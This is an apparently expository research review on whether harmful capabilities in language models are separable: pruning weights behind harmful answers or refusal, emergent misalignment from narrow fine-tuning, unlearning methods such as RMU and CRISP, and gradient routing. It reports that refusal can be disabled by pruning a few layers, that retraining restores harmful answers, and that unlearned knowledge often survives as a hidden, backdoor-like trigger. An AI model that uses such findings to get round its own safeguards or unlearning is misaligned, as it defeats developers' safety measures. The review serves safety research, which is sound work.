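The weights are also necessary but not sufficient for harmful answers. A model that keeps only these weights can't produce anything, because a harmful answer also depends on the parts of the model that handle ordinary language.

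The weights involved in producing harmful answers are spread across many layers. In Llama, pruning them within half of the layers matched the effect of pruning them throughout the network, but no quarter of the layers was enough. In the Qwen models, half of the layers was not enough either. Refusal was more localized. In each model, the researchers could disable it by pruning the relevant weights in five to seven consecutive layers, or 11% to 16% of all layers. A search for the layers responsible for harmful answers could therefore easily miss the separation that is visible in individual weights.

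### Factual knowledge as a control

If the method could isolate any ability, its success with harmful answers would be weak evidence about how models organise harm in particular. Orgad and colleagues therefore used it to look for weights behind factual recall, replacing the harmful requests with 1,000 trivia questions. They varied p and q and measured both trivia accuracy and the ability to give harmful answers.

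Factual recall wasn't separable in this way. When the researchers targeted it, harmful answers declined roughly in proportion to trivia accuracy in all three models. Targeting harmful answers, by contrast, had reduced them a great deal before trivia accuracy fell much.

One possible reason is that the dependence is one-way, as with a large parity that a network builds from small ones. A specific harmful answer requires facts, and the grader rewards specific information, so a model that has lost factual knowledge should score lower even if it complies just as often. But answering trivia questions doesn't require the ability to write harmful instructions.

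The control also targeted factual recall as a whole, so it doesn't show that a single fact or subject is inseparable from the rest. The editing experiments suggest that single facts can be changed with much less damage. But the control does show that the result for harmful answers isn't one the method produces for every target.

### The effect of safety training

Orgad and colleagues think that alignment training, which teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, creates much of the separation. In the version of Llama 3.1 8B without this training, pruning could reduce harmful answers by only 47.5% before trivia accuracy fell by more than 5 points. In the aligned version, the reduction was 92.2%. Before alignment training, the ability to produce harmful answers was already separable in both Qwen models, but they also refused or gave warnings on 40% to 48% of harmful requests,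 which suggests that their original training data included examples of refusal.

The best evidence comes from OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released copies from successive stages of training. The early stages teach the model to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate good answers, including refusals. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to favour the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning follows. The table shows the largest reduction in harmful answers achieved with a loss of at most 10 points of trivia accuracy.

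| Stage just completed | Refusal left in place | Refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47.1% | not tested |
| Mid-training | 54.7% | not tested |
| Long-context training | 77.6% | not tested |
| SFT | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| DPO | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After SFT, pruning mostly made the model refuse more, and the effect shrank when the researchers disabled refusal. After DPO, pruning made the model worse at producing harmful answers even when it couldn't refuse. A Mistral 7B model trained to follow instructions, but not explicitly for safety, resembled the SFT stage, with a reduction of 39.7% when refusal was disabled.

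The 10-point limit is generous because these OLMo models initially answered only 33% to 45% of the trivia questions correctly. With a 5-point limit and refusal disabled, the reductions after the last three stages were 38.5%, 83.1% and 72.8%, so the reduction still jumps after SFT. The stages also differ in their data and total amount of training. Orgad and colleagues accept that they would need a controlled experiment to show that DPO itself caused the change.

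Other studies also find that refusal changes around this point. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) put examples of compliance with harmless requests into the prompts of a larger OLMo model. The examples made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests after SFT, but not after DPO. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found that OLMo has a direction for refusal by the end of SFT, and that ablating it changes the refusal rate more in the later stages. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), six versions of a model refused at similar rates after SFT but diverged during identical DPO training, depending on the data used at the end of their pretraining. All three studies measured refusal, so they don't test whether DPO reorganises the weights behind harmful answers.

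Separability also seems to depend on model size. Among the Qwen2.5 models, harmful answers weren't separable at 1.5 billion weights, were separable at 7 billion but with a significant loss of ordinary ability, and were most separable at 14 and 32 billion. This agrees with Han and colleagues' finding that larger models are more modular across broad domains.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion in five Llama and Qwen models. They compared each model's weights before and after alignment training and took the main directions of change as candidates for a "safety subspace". They then trained the aligned models on mathematics with 20% harmful examples mixed in, and removed the part of the resulting weight change that lay along those directions. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together, and mathematical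 ability fell faster than when they removed random directions.

These results can both be right. Each direction in the study by Ponkshe and colleagues combines many weights, while Orgad and colleagues chose weights one at a time, so a separation could exist among individual weights but not among directions. The studies also had different targets, since Ponkshe and colleagues looked for what makes a model safe and Orgad and colleagues looked for what lets it produce harmful text.

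### Producing, refusing and recognising harm

A model can write a harmful answer, refuse to write it, say whether a request is harmful, or explain why. Orgad and colleagues looked for weights behind each ability and pruned each set separately. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B.

| | Intact | Harmful-answer weights pruned | Refusal weights pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
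| Refuses harmful requests | 85% | 99% | 6% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Calls harmless requests harmful | 2% | 32% | 39% |

In the first two columns, the researchers bypassed refusal when measuring everything except the refusal rate, because the pruned model would otherwise have refused even to explain why a request was harmful.

Pruning the harmful-answer weights nearly eliminated harmful answers and left refusal working, while pruning the refusal weights did the reverse. Orgad and colleagues call this a double dissociation. They also report that the sets of weights for the four abilities barely overlap, with Jaccard indices below 0.033. For refusal and harmful answers, however, the low overlap follows from the method, which scores weights on the same harmful answers and puts the most positive in the refusal set and the most negative in the other. The pruning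 results are better evidence that the two abilities are separate.

Pruning the harmful-answer weights impaired recognition of harm more than the claim of separation suggests. Afterward, Llama still identified every harmful request but wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless ones. In the smaller Qwen model, the score for explanations fell from 5.0 to 3.9.

Pruning refusal also damaged explanations of why requests were harmful. With a more aggressive method of removing refusal, the smaller Qwen model gave fluent but absurd reasons. For example, it said a request to pirate software was harmful because "pirate software" is an ambiguous phrase. In Llama, the researchers found no way to remove the ability to recognise harm without also destroying the ability to answer trivia accurately and write coherently.

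Work on activations supports the distinction between recognising harm and refusing. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness, at the end of the user's request, and another for refusal, at the end of the whole prompt. When they asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", so the models still judged the request harmless. They also report in the abstract that training a model to accept harmful requests barely alters its internal judgement of harm.

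A reader of the authors' summary objected that answering "No" to a question isn't a refusal, so the second direction may simply encourage negative words. The authors agreed that this is possible. The objection weakens the case for calling it a refusal direction, but not the case that it differs from harmfulness.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, though the directions for safety-related refusals were more alike. The analysis also found a core of SAE features common to all the kinds, along with features specific to each. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that refusal also depends on the model's persona. Pushing two models towards a compliant persona suppressed refusal, and removing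 the persona's direction in certain late layers restored it.

If a model can recognise harm and still comply, this kind of modularity is a weakness. *HARC* (2026) therefore proposes further training that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together, which would deliberately make the network less modular.

### How narrow training spreads

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can change its behaviour elsewhere. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, they fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws, and the models then began to give toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions. Training on secure code didn't have this effect. Training on the same flawed code mostly didn't either when the prompts presented it as material for a security course, so the flaws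 alone can't explain the change.

Emergent misalignment does spread, but unevenly. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Betley and colleagues saw misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the effect as broad but uneven. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the rates depend on how researchers grade the answers, and it distinguishes emergent misalignment from a simple weakening of refusal.

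Researchers still dispute why fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples causes misaligned answers elsewhere. One explanation is that the model infers what kind of character would write the bad examples, then answers as that character everywhere. Another is that training changes directions that serve the narrow task but also happen to affect unrelated behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested these explanations in one Qwen model. Removing a small set of persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same directions to a model without this fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But keeping the weight updates out of these directions made almost no difference, which favours the first explanation.

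Orgad and colleagues looked for the individual weights involved in producing harmful answers. They used three sets of examples, covering bad medical advice, extreme sports and risky financial advice. For each set, they fine-tuned a copy of the model, collected the copy's answers to 1,000 new prompts, and used those answers to score the original model's weights. They then pruned the original model before fine-tuning it. They counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it was coherent, misaligned and outside the subject of the training.

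Pruning reduced emergent misalignment in every model and for every subject. In one example, a model trained on risky financial advice told a bored user to try street racing at night, while the pruned version suggested daydreaming about life changes. The pruned models still learned the narrow behaviour just as well as the unpruned ones, even on the prompts used to choose the weights to prune. So the narrow behaviour and its spread depend on partly different weights.

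In most cases, pruning weights found with one subject also reduced the spread of misalignment from another. Misalignment spreads through parameters the subjects share, and removing some of them beforehand limits it. Pruning usually did little damage to other abilities, but pruning for extreme sports made the smaller Qwen model significantly worse at coding. Pruning the weights behind harmful answers affected emergent misalignment only occasionally and more weakly, so harmful answers and emergent misalignment don't seem to depend on a single module for harm.

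### The tendency to answer and the knowledge in the answer

Orgad and colleagues also trained their pruned models on a small set of harmful examples, and this largely restored the harmful answers. Such a small set couldn't have taught the models everything they then wrote, so most of the knowledge must have survived the pruning. This recovery is stronger evidence of surviving knowledge than the models' ability to explain harm, because someone can explain why malware is dangerous without knowing how to write it.

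The recovery was incomplete. A second grader, which rated how useful each answer would be to a malicious user, gave the retrained intact models a median of 9 out of 10 and the retrained pruned models lower scores on average. Some of the pruned models' answers had the layout and vocabulary of a harmful answer but no usable content. The first grader often scored these answers nearly as high as usable ones, so its scores probably overstate how much ability came back.

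A different weight edit seems to have a similar limit. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) tested its edit in longer conversations, and the results suggest that the edit bypasses the harmful capability without removing it.

In both cases, the edit mainly affects a disposition. That could be enough for a company that keeps its model's weights private and controls further training. It offers much less protection once the weights are public, since anyone can retrain the model. A developer who releases the weights would have to remove the underlying hazardous knowledge.

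## Can dangerous knowledge be unlearned without damaging what lies near it?

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model and keep the rest. A developer supplies a forget set, such as papers about dangerous viruses, and a retain set of text the model should still handle normally. The best-known method lowers a model's score on hazardous questions nearly to chance and barely lowers its scores on general tests. But it seriously damages the model's knowledge of the most closely related harmless subjects, and the hazardous knowledge may still be in the model.

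### A benchmark for hazardous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 3,668 multiple-choice questions for measuring hazardous knowledge. Of these, 1,273 concern biosecurity, 1,987 concern cybersecurity, and the rest concern chemical weapons and explosives. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Because publishing the most dangerous knowledge would itself be dangerous, the questions instead cover knowledge that leads up to it, resembles it or forms part of it.

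The researchers kept 122 biosecurity questions private because they contained sensitive information, and used them to check the proxy. A model scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. A low score suggests that a model lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but a high score doesn't show that the model could help build a weapon, which also requires combining many pieces of knowledge in the right order.

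### Gradient ascent and RMU

The simplest way to unlearn is to run training backwards. Ordinary training lowers the loss −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Gradient ascent raises this loss on the forget set, usually while lowering it on the retain set. A recent version, weighted gradient ascent (WGA), minimises

L = (loss on the retain set) − λ × (average of pᵅ × (−log p) on the forget set)

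where λ sets the balance between forgetting and retaining. Without the factor pᵅ, the method has a problem, because −log p has no upper limit. The model can keep improving its score by making unlikely tokens even less likely, which damages it without removing any more knowledge. The factor gives such tokens less weight. With α = 0.1, a token with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.99, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a weight of 0.5.

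Li, Pan and colleagues introduced a method that works on the model's activations instead of its output. They call it representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Its first term is

L_forget = average over forget-set tokens of |h(t) − c·u|²

Here h(t) is the activation for token t at a chosen layer, u is a random direction fixed at the start, and c is a large number. The term is smallest when every token of hazardous text produces the same large, meaningless activation. Later layers then receive little information that would help the model answer a question about the subject.

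The model could satisfy this term by producing c·u for all text, so a second term holds the activations for other text in place:

L_retain = average over retain-set tokens of |h(t) − h₀(t)|²

where h₀(t) is the original model's activation. RMU minimises L_forget + α·L_retain, and changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, L_forget has a natural stopping point, since it can't fall below zero.

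The researchers trained on biology papers and on code and documents from GitHub, not on the WMDP questions. The table shows accuracy before and after RMU. MMLU is a test that covers many school and university subjects.

| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi 34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
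| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

RMU removed roughly 80% to 90% of the accuracy above guessing and lowered MMLU by one or two points. In Zephyr, three earlier methods removed less of that accuracy and lowered MMLU more. The one that removed the most biosecurity knowledge left biosecurity accuracy at 43.8% and reduced MMLU to 51.2%.

The MMLU average does not show the damage to neighbouring subjects. Zephyr kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science, but its scores on virology and computer security fell sharply. The retain set may be partly responsible, because it consisted of general encyclopaedia articles, so nothing in the training served to preserve harmless knowledge of virology.

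Li, Pan and colleagues assembled retain sets of harmless biology and code, but they found that RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set. Otherwise the model could relearn what it was supposed to forget. This suggests that the harmless and hazardous material have a good deal in common.

They did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure whether the benefits would outweigh the harm to general ability. They also warn that unlearning cybersecurity may hurt defenders as much as attackers, and suggest giving approved users access to the original model. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) add in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model may combine individually harmless pieces of information for a harmful purpose, so preventing the harm could mean removing information with many good uses. A more precise unlearning method would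 not solve this problem, because the harmful and good uses need the same information.

### Does entanglement make unlearning more costly?

Researchers have long suspected that unlearning does more damage when the target knowledge shares structure with knowledge the model should keep. Earlier evidence was indirect, because studies varied the data or the unlearning algorithm and kept the model the same. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) instead trained six models in which biology was entangled with other subjects to different degrees, then applied the same unlearning methods and data to each.

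The models had 254 million weights each and were trained on English Wikipedia. Articles on biology, about 3.7% of the text, formed the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment were labeled "adjacent" and were not used in the unlearning. The retain set was everything else, including history, culture and the remaining sciences.

The researchers varied the entanglement with selective gradient masking, in which training on biology articles updates only a small reserved set of weights. They applied this masking to the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps.

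They checked the result by comparing the models' final-layer activations on 1,024 articles from each group. The more masking they used, the more clearly the activations for biology separated from the rest, on all three measures. The biggest change came between 40% and 60% masking, which split the models into a more entangled group and a less entangled one. Retained and adjacent subjects also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much as retained subjects and biology did. They suspect this happened because adjacent articles contain some biology.

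The three unlearning methods were WGA, RMU and weight divergence regularisation (WDR). WDR never uses the forget set. It trains on the retain set while pushing the weights θ as far as possible from their original values θ⁰:

L = (loss on the retain set) − λ × √(average of (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²)

The retain set protects some of the model's knowledge, and the rest deteriorates as the weights move.

The researchers compared the models when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, meaning that the typical probability of the correct next token in a biology article had fallen to about two thirds of its original value (e^−0.4 ≈ 0.67). The table shows how much greater the damage was in the most entangled model than in the less entangled group.

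| Method | Damage to retained subjects | Damage to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 times as much | about 4 times as much |
| WDR | about 1.3 times as much | slightly more |
| RMU | about 4 times as much | no clear difference |

The results for WGA are the clearest, since the models fell into the same two groups as in the activation measures. For WDR, the differences were about as large as the measurement uncertainty. The one exception in RMU's results was the model with 20% masking, which did about as well as the less entangled group, although its activations were like those of the more entangled models.

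The choice of method affected the damage far more than the entanglement did. RMU damaged retained subjects around a hundred times less than WDR, so the factor of four for RMU is a ratio between two very small numbers. Such small damage may also be why the researchers could not detect an effect on adjacent subjects with RMU. Adjacent subjects were generally damaged more than retained ones, as expected, because they are closer to biology and the methods did nothing to protect them.

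Wybitul and colleagues caution that they could not change entanglement alone. Masking changes how a model is trained, which may affect other properties, probably including where knowledge is stored. It was designed to concentrate a subject in its reserved weights, which here were one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. Biology may therefore have been easier to remove partly because it was stored in fewer places, and not only because it shared less with other subjects. They also trained only one model for each level of masking, so chance variation in training could explain some of the differences. But the experiment rules out differences in the data or the unlearning algorithm as explanations, which earlier studies could not.

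### Damage to entities with overlapping representations

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, measured overlap between the representations of individual entities, such as people, brands and medical terms, in two fully trained models with 7 and 8 billion weights. They made the models unlearn one set of entities, then tested a second set that they had not targeted. The two sets overlapped strongly, meaning that their activations pointed in nearly the same direction in at least one layer. A language model graded the unlearned models' knowledge of each entity from 0 to 1.

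| Entities unlearned | Loss on the overlapping entities | Loss on unrelated entities |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for their overlap | 0.331 | 0.082 |
| The same number chosen at random | 0.052 | 0.027 |

The damage therefore depended mostly on which entities the researchers unlearned, not how many. The average drop was slightly larger for the entities they wanted to keep (0.33) than for those they were trying to remove (0.29).

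Gentler unlearning didn't solve the problem. In one test, the researchers varied training from one to eight passes over the data. The loss on the overlapping entities rose from 0.07 to 0.86, and the loss on the intended ones rose from 0.03 to 0.80, so no setting made the model forget only what it was supposed to forget.

Repairing the damage was only partly successful. In the Llama model, further training brought the average score on the overlapping entities back to 0.78, but it also raised the score on the entities that should have stayed forgotten from 0.40 to 0.56.

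Li, Zhu and colleagues stress that overlapping entities need not be related in meaning, but many may be, since Prieto and colleagues found that related words cluster together when a network compresses real text. The comparison with random entities is also weakened by the possibility that the model didn't forget the entities in both requests equally thoroughly, even though each request contained the same number.

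### When entangled facts are easier to remove

Entanglement can also affect whether the targeted knowledge itself survives unlearning. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied this with questions about Harry Potter and US senators. They measured entanglement from texts rather than from the model, using a network for each subject that linked names mentioned in the same book chapter or Wikipedia article. A prompt scored higher if it mentioned more names and if those names were closer in the network to the most prominent ones.

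The study compared two unlearning methods in four models with 2.7 billion to 13 billion weights. One overwrites a fact by training the model to give a generic continuation. The other uses gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing the model's other outputs.

| | Correlation between a prompt's entanglement and correct recall |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.39 to 0.51 |
| After overwriting | 0.16 to 0.33 |
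| After gradient ascent | −0.25 to −0.14 |

Before unlearning, the models recalled well-connected facts better than less connected ones. Overwriting weakened this relationship, while gradient ascent reversed it for both subjects in all four models. Shah and colleagues suggest that a well-connected fact shares parameters with many others in the forget set, so gradient ascent on any of them damages those parameters again and further weakens recall of the well-connected fact.

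The test for a causal link was to rewrite prompts to mention more well-connected names without changing the question. This raised recall from 11% to 69% after overwriting and lowered it from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent.

Shared parameters are not the only possible explanation. An extra name gives the model another clue, which could raise recall whether or not facts share parameters. After gradient ascent, an extra name from the forbidden subject might make the model suppress its answer more strongly. The correlations are also modest, since even −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in recall. But if facts within a subject do share parameters, unlearning the whole subject may be easier than unlearning its facts one at a time, because weakening one fact would help weaken the others. Unwanted damage would come only from parameters shared with facts outside the subject.

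### Does it help to know where the knowledge is?

If dangerous knowledge has its own location in a network, a developer could limit damage to nearby knowledge by changing only the weights there. Wybitul and colleagues point to three controlled studies of this idea. Guo and colleagues' *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2025) uses mechanistic analysis to choose which parts of a model to change. Lee and colleagues' *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025) examines methods that attribute knowledge to particular parameters. *LACUNA* (2026) is a testbed for measuring how precisely an unlearning method finds the right parameters.

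The editing experiments give some reason for doubt, since tracing where a fact was stored didn't help Hase and colleagues edit it. Some knowledge may also not be stored in one compact place. Recalling a single fact usually involves many neurons, and Orgad and colleagues could not isolate factual recall as a whole.

Another approach is to identify the directions that harmless knowledge depends on and avoid changing them. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that existing methods fail partly because they disturb general representations. Their method finds the most common directions in the model's activations and gradients and removes them before computing each update, so that the update acts only on what is specific to the target facts.

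A simplified case shows both the benefit and the harm. A gradient update for one input, a, also changes the output for another input, b, in proportion to their dot product a·b, much as a ROME edit to one key also affects others. Suppose a and b have length 1, and 90% of each vector's squared length lies along a shared direction that means roughly "this is about viruses". The remaining parts are perpendicular to each other. Then a·b = 0.9, so the output for b undergoes 90% of the change meant for a.

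If the developer first removes the shared direction from the update, b doesn't change. But the update now acts on only a tenth of a's squared length, so it has to be ten times as large to have the same effect on a. Any accidental overlap between a's specific part and some third fact then does ten times as much damage. This damage grows as the dangerous fact shares more with harmless ones.

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) applies a similar idea to pairs of requests that differ mainly in purpose, such as checking a security patch and exploiting the flaw it fixes. The method records activations on harmless requests and blocks any weight change along the directions those activations occupy, much as AlphaEdit does for facts. It protects the harmless material closest to the target, whereas earlier methods of this kind protected general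 text.

In the layers that the method modifies, 8% of the dimensions captured 95% of the variation in activations on harmless requests, which seemed to leave plenty of room for such changes. But the method had to reserve between 27% and 73% of the dimensions to capture 99% of the variation, so harmless requests also make weak use of many other dimensions.

A version that edits the weights in a single step left accuracy on the matched harmless questions at 99.6% or higher. But it reduced WMDP cybersecurity accuracy only from 41.1% to 39.1% in a Gemma model and from 38.4% to 31.5% in a Granite model. These drops removed about an eighth of Gemma's accuracy above guessing and about half of Granite's. RMU had removed around 80% of the accuracy above guessing in other models, but it did much more damage to their general knowledge of computer security. A version based on gradient ascent reduced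 compliance with harmful requests from 22.5% to 3.9% in a Qwen model, but only from 30.6% to 23.3% in Gemma.

The drops on WMDP may be small because much of what a model needs to answer these questions lies in the directions the method protects. If so, the method avoids damaging neighbouring knowledge largely by leaving the shared part of the dangerous knowledge intact. The edit may also be too weak for other reasons, such as the small number of layers it changes.

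### Removing features instead of weights

Sparse autoencoders are another way to identify the knowledge to target. If a feature represents only dangerous virology, suppressing it should leave the model's other knowledge of biology intact.

The first results were mixed. *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell et al., 2024) found that suppressing a single biology feature could make a model fail some WMDP questions with minimal side effects outside biology. Features had to be set to negative values, because setting them to zero was ineffective. Suppressing several features at once covered more topics, but the side effects were at least as large as RMU's.

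Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, tried to reduce the side effects by intervening less often. They selected features that are common in hazardous biology texts and very rare in harmless ones. In one version, they forced a selected feature to a large negative value whenever its activation rose above a small threshold. In the other, called refusal clamp, they forced a single different feature, labelled as related to refusal, to a large negative value whenever any selected feature rose above the threshold.

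| Gemma 2 2B | WMDP biosecurity | Four unrelated or distantly related subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamping the selected features | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Both versions suppressed more of the hazardous answers than RMU, but they did more damage to the other subjects (history, geography, computer science and human ageing). This is surprising because the features were chosen for responding to dangerous biology. The damage suggests that the features were also active on some unrelated text, or that the autoencoder was too imprecise. The test also leaves out virology, where we would expect the most damage.

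Clamping leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without it. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses features to guide a permanent change to the weights. It selects features that are much more active on hazardous texts than on harmless texts from the same field. It then trains the model to reduce those features' activity on hazardous texts while preserving the model's activations on harmless ones. A further loss term keeps the model's writing coherent on topics near the target.

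They compared CRISP with RMU and with ELM, which trains a model to treat the target subject as if it were a harmless one. The results below are for biosecurity in Llama 3.1 8B. Fluency is a score from 0 to 2 for texts about biological topics, including infection.

| | Hazardous questions | School and college biology | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
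| ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 0.25 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |

CRISP lost 2.7 points on ordinary biology, while RMU lost 9.1. CRISP also removed more of the hazardous answers. In Gemma 2 2B, CRISP lost 0.8 points and RMU lost 6.5, though RMU removed slightly more hazardous answers. The differences in cybersecurity were smaller, and in Llama, RMU did slightly better than CRISP on harmless computer science.

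The sample outputs show the same pattern. Given the opening words of a sentence about how viruses replicate, RMU's version of Llama soon broke down into strings of small words, while CRISP's version gave a readable explanation. CRISP's version still scored well below the original model on fluency, so CRISP also affected how the model handled the surrounding subject.

These results are better than we might expect from Li and Subramani's finding that features were no more specific than neurons for whole tasks. But CRISP doesn't rely on the features alone, because it also trains the model to preserve its activations on harmless biology. The ordinary biology questions are also not the hardest test, since in the original experiments RMU caused little damage in college biology and the most in virology.

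### Is the knowledge gone?

A low score on WMDP can mean that a model has lost the knowledge or that it no longer uses it on the test. To try to tell which, Li, Pan and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the right answer from the activations of models unlearned with RMU. At every layer, the classifiers did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for wording that would draw out an answer. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original model and still failed after 2,500 on the unlearned one, but they tried only one question from each field.

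The classifiers' failure is weaker evidence of unlearning than it seems, because RMU trains the model to replace its activations on hazardous text with a large meaningless vector. A classifier reading those activations could fail even if the weights still contained everything needed to answer. Li, Pan and colleagues note that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, since it changes only three layers.

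In the second of their two posts, Shone and Dunlap studied publicly available models that had undergone unlearning on cybersecurity text. They compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. When the unlearning generalises, they say, its mechanism is similar to a backdoor, a behaviour that a particular kind of input triggers.

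In the usual test, a model chooses a letter from A to D. Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. 新智元's Chinese news report on the study, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), says that by this measure, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. It adds that some of the 23 had scored close to guessing on the usual test.

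According to 新智元, the unlearning methods hid the knowledge in two main ways. Some trained the model to disrupt its processing when the input is about cybersecurity, and these produced the lowest scores on the usual test. Others, including gradient ascent, let the answer form in the middle layers but suppressed it near the output.

The result shows that a score near 25% on the usual test is poor evidence that the knowledge was removed. It doesn't show that these models kept all of their original ability, because recognising the right answer among four is much easier than explaining how to carry out an attack, and a model could rule out some wrong answers by general reasoning.

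Researchers at Microsoft and UMass recovered facts that models had supposedly forgotten in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). Brief retraining can also restore much of the knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed.

If unlearning mostly installs a trigger, a model may fail a harmless virology question because the question resembles hazardous text closely enough to set off the disruption, even if the answer depends on entirely separate facts. The damage to neighbouring subjects would then depend on how well the model can tell harmless text from hazardous text, and would be weak evidence about whether it stores the two kinds of knowledge separately.

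This also affects how to interpret the entanglement experiment. Wybitul and colleagues measured entanglement by how distinct a model's activations on biology were from its activations on other subjects, and a trigger depends on that distinctness. They measured forgetting by the rise in loss on biology articles, but loss would also rise if the model kept the knowledge and disrupted its own processing of those articles. For RMU at least, the experiment may show only that less entangled knowledge is easier to hide selectively, not that it is easier to remove.

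## Can a capability be trained into a part that can be removed?

Unlearning has to remove knowledge that may already be spread through a finished model. A developer who controls training can instead keep the dangerous text out of the data, or confine what the model learns from that text to a chosen set of weights and then delete them. In models with up to 5 billion weights, deleting the chosen weights has worked about as well as filtering the data. Neither method can remove what a model learns from the rest of the text.

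### Leaving the text out

Data filtering removes text about a dangerous subject before training begins. It works whether or not networks are modular, because the model never learns from that text and there is nothing to separate afterwards. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note that developers of leading models increasingly use filtering, and that it withstands retraining better than unlearning does.

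Filtering depends on finding the text to remove in an enormous collection. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the hazardous text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Using it meant discarding more than 8% of the training data, over half of it harmless. A less sensitive classifier would discard less harmless text but miss more hazardous text, and larger models may be able to learn from only a few missed examples.

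Filtering also gives a developer only one set of abilities per training run. To offer advanced virology only to vetted laboratories, the developer has to train two models.

### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a way to train on the dangerous text but control where the model stores what it learns. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. In gradient routing, the type of data decides which weights may change. In its simplest form, the change to a weight w after an example x is

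change in w = −η × mask(w, x) × ∂L(x)/∂w

Here L is the loss, η is a small number that sets the speed of learning, and the mask is usually 0 or 1. The model still uses a weight with a mask of 0 to make its prediction, but training on that example doesn't change the weight.

To remove a capability, the researchers add neurons to some layers, route the target text to them during training, and delete them afterward. A little more training repairs the damage to the model's general performance.

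They first tried this on a small model trained on children's stories, aiming to remove its ability to predict stories that mention trees or forests. When they labelled only some of those stories, routing removed more of this ability than filtering did, but it also did more damage to the model's predictions of other stories. When they labelled all of them, the filtered model was the most resistant to retraining.

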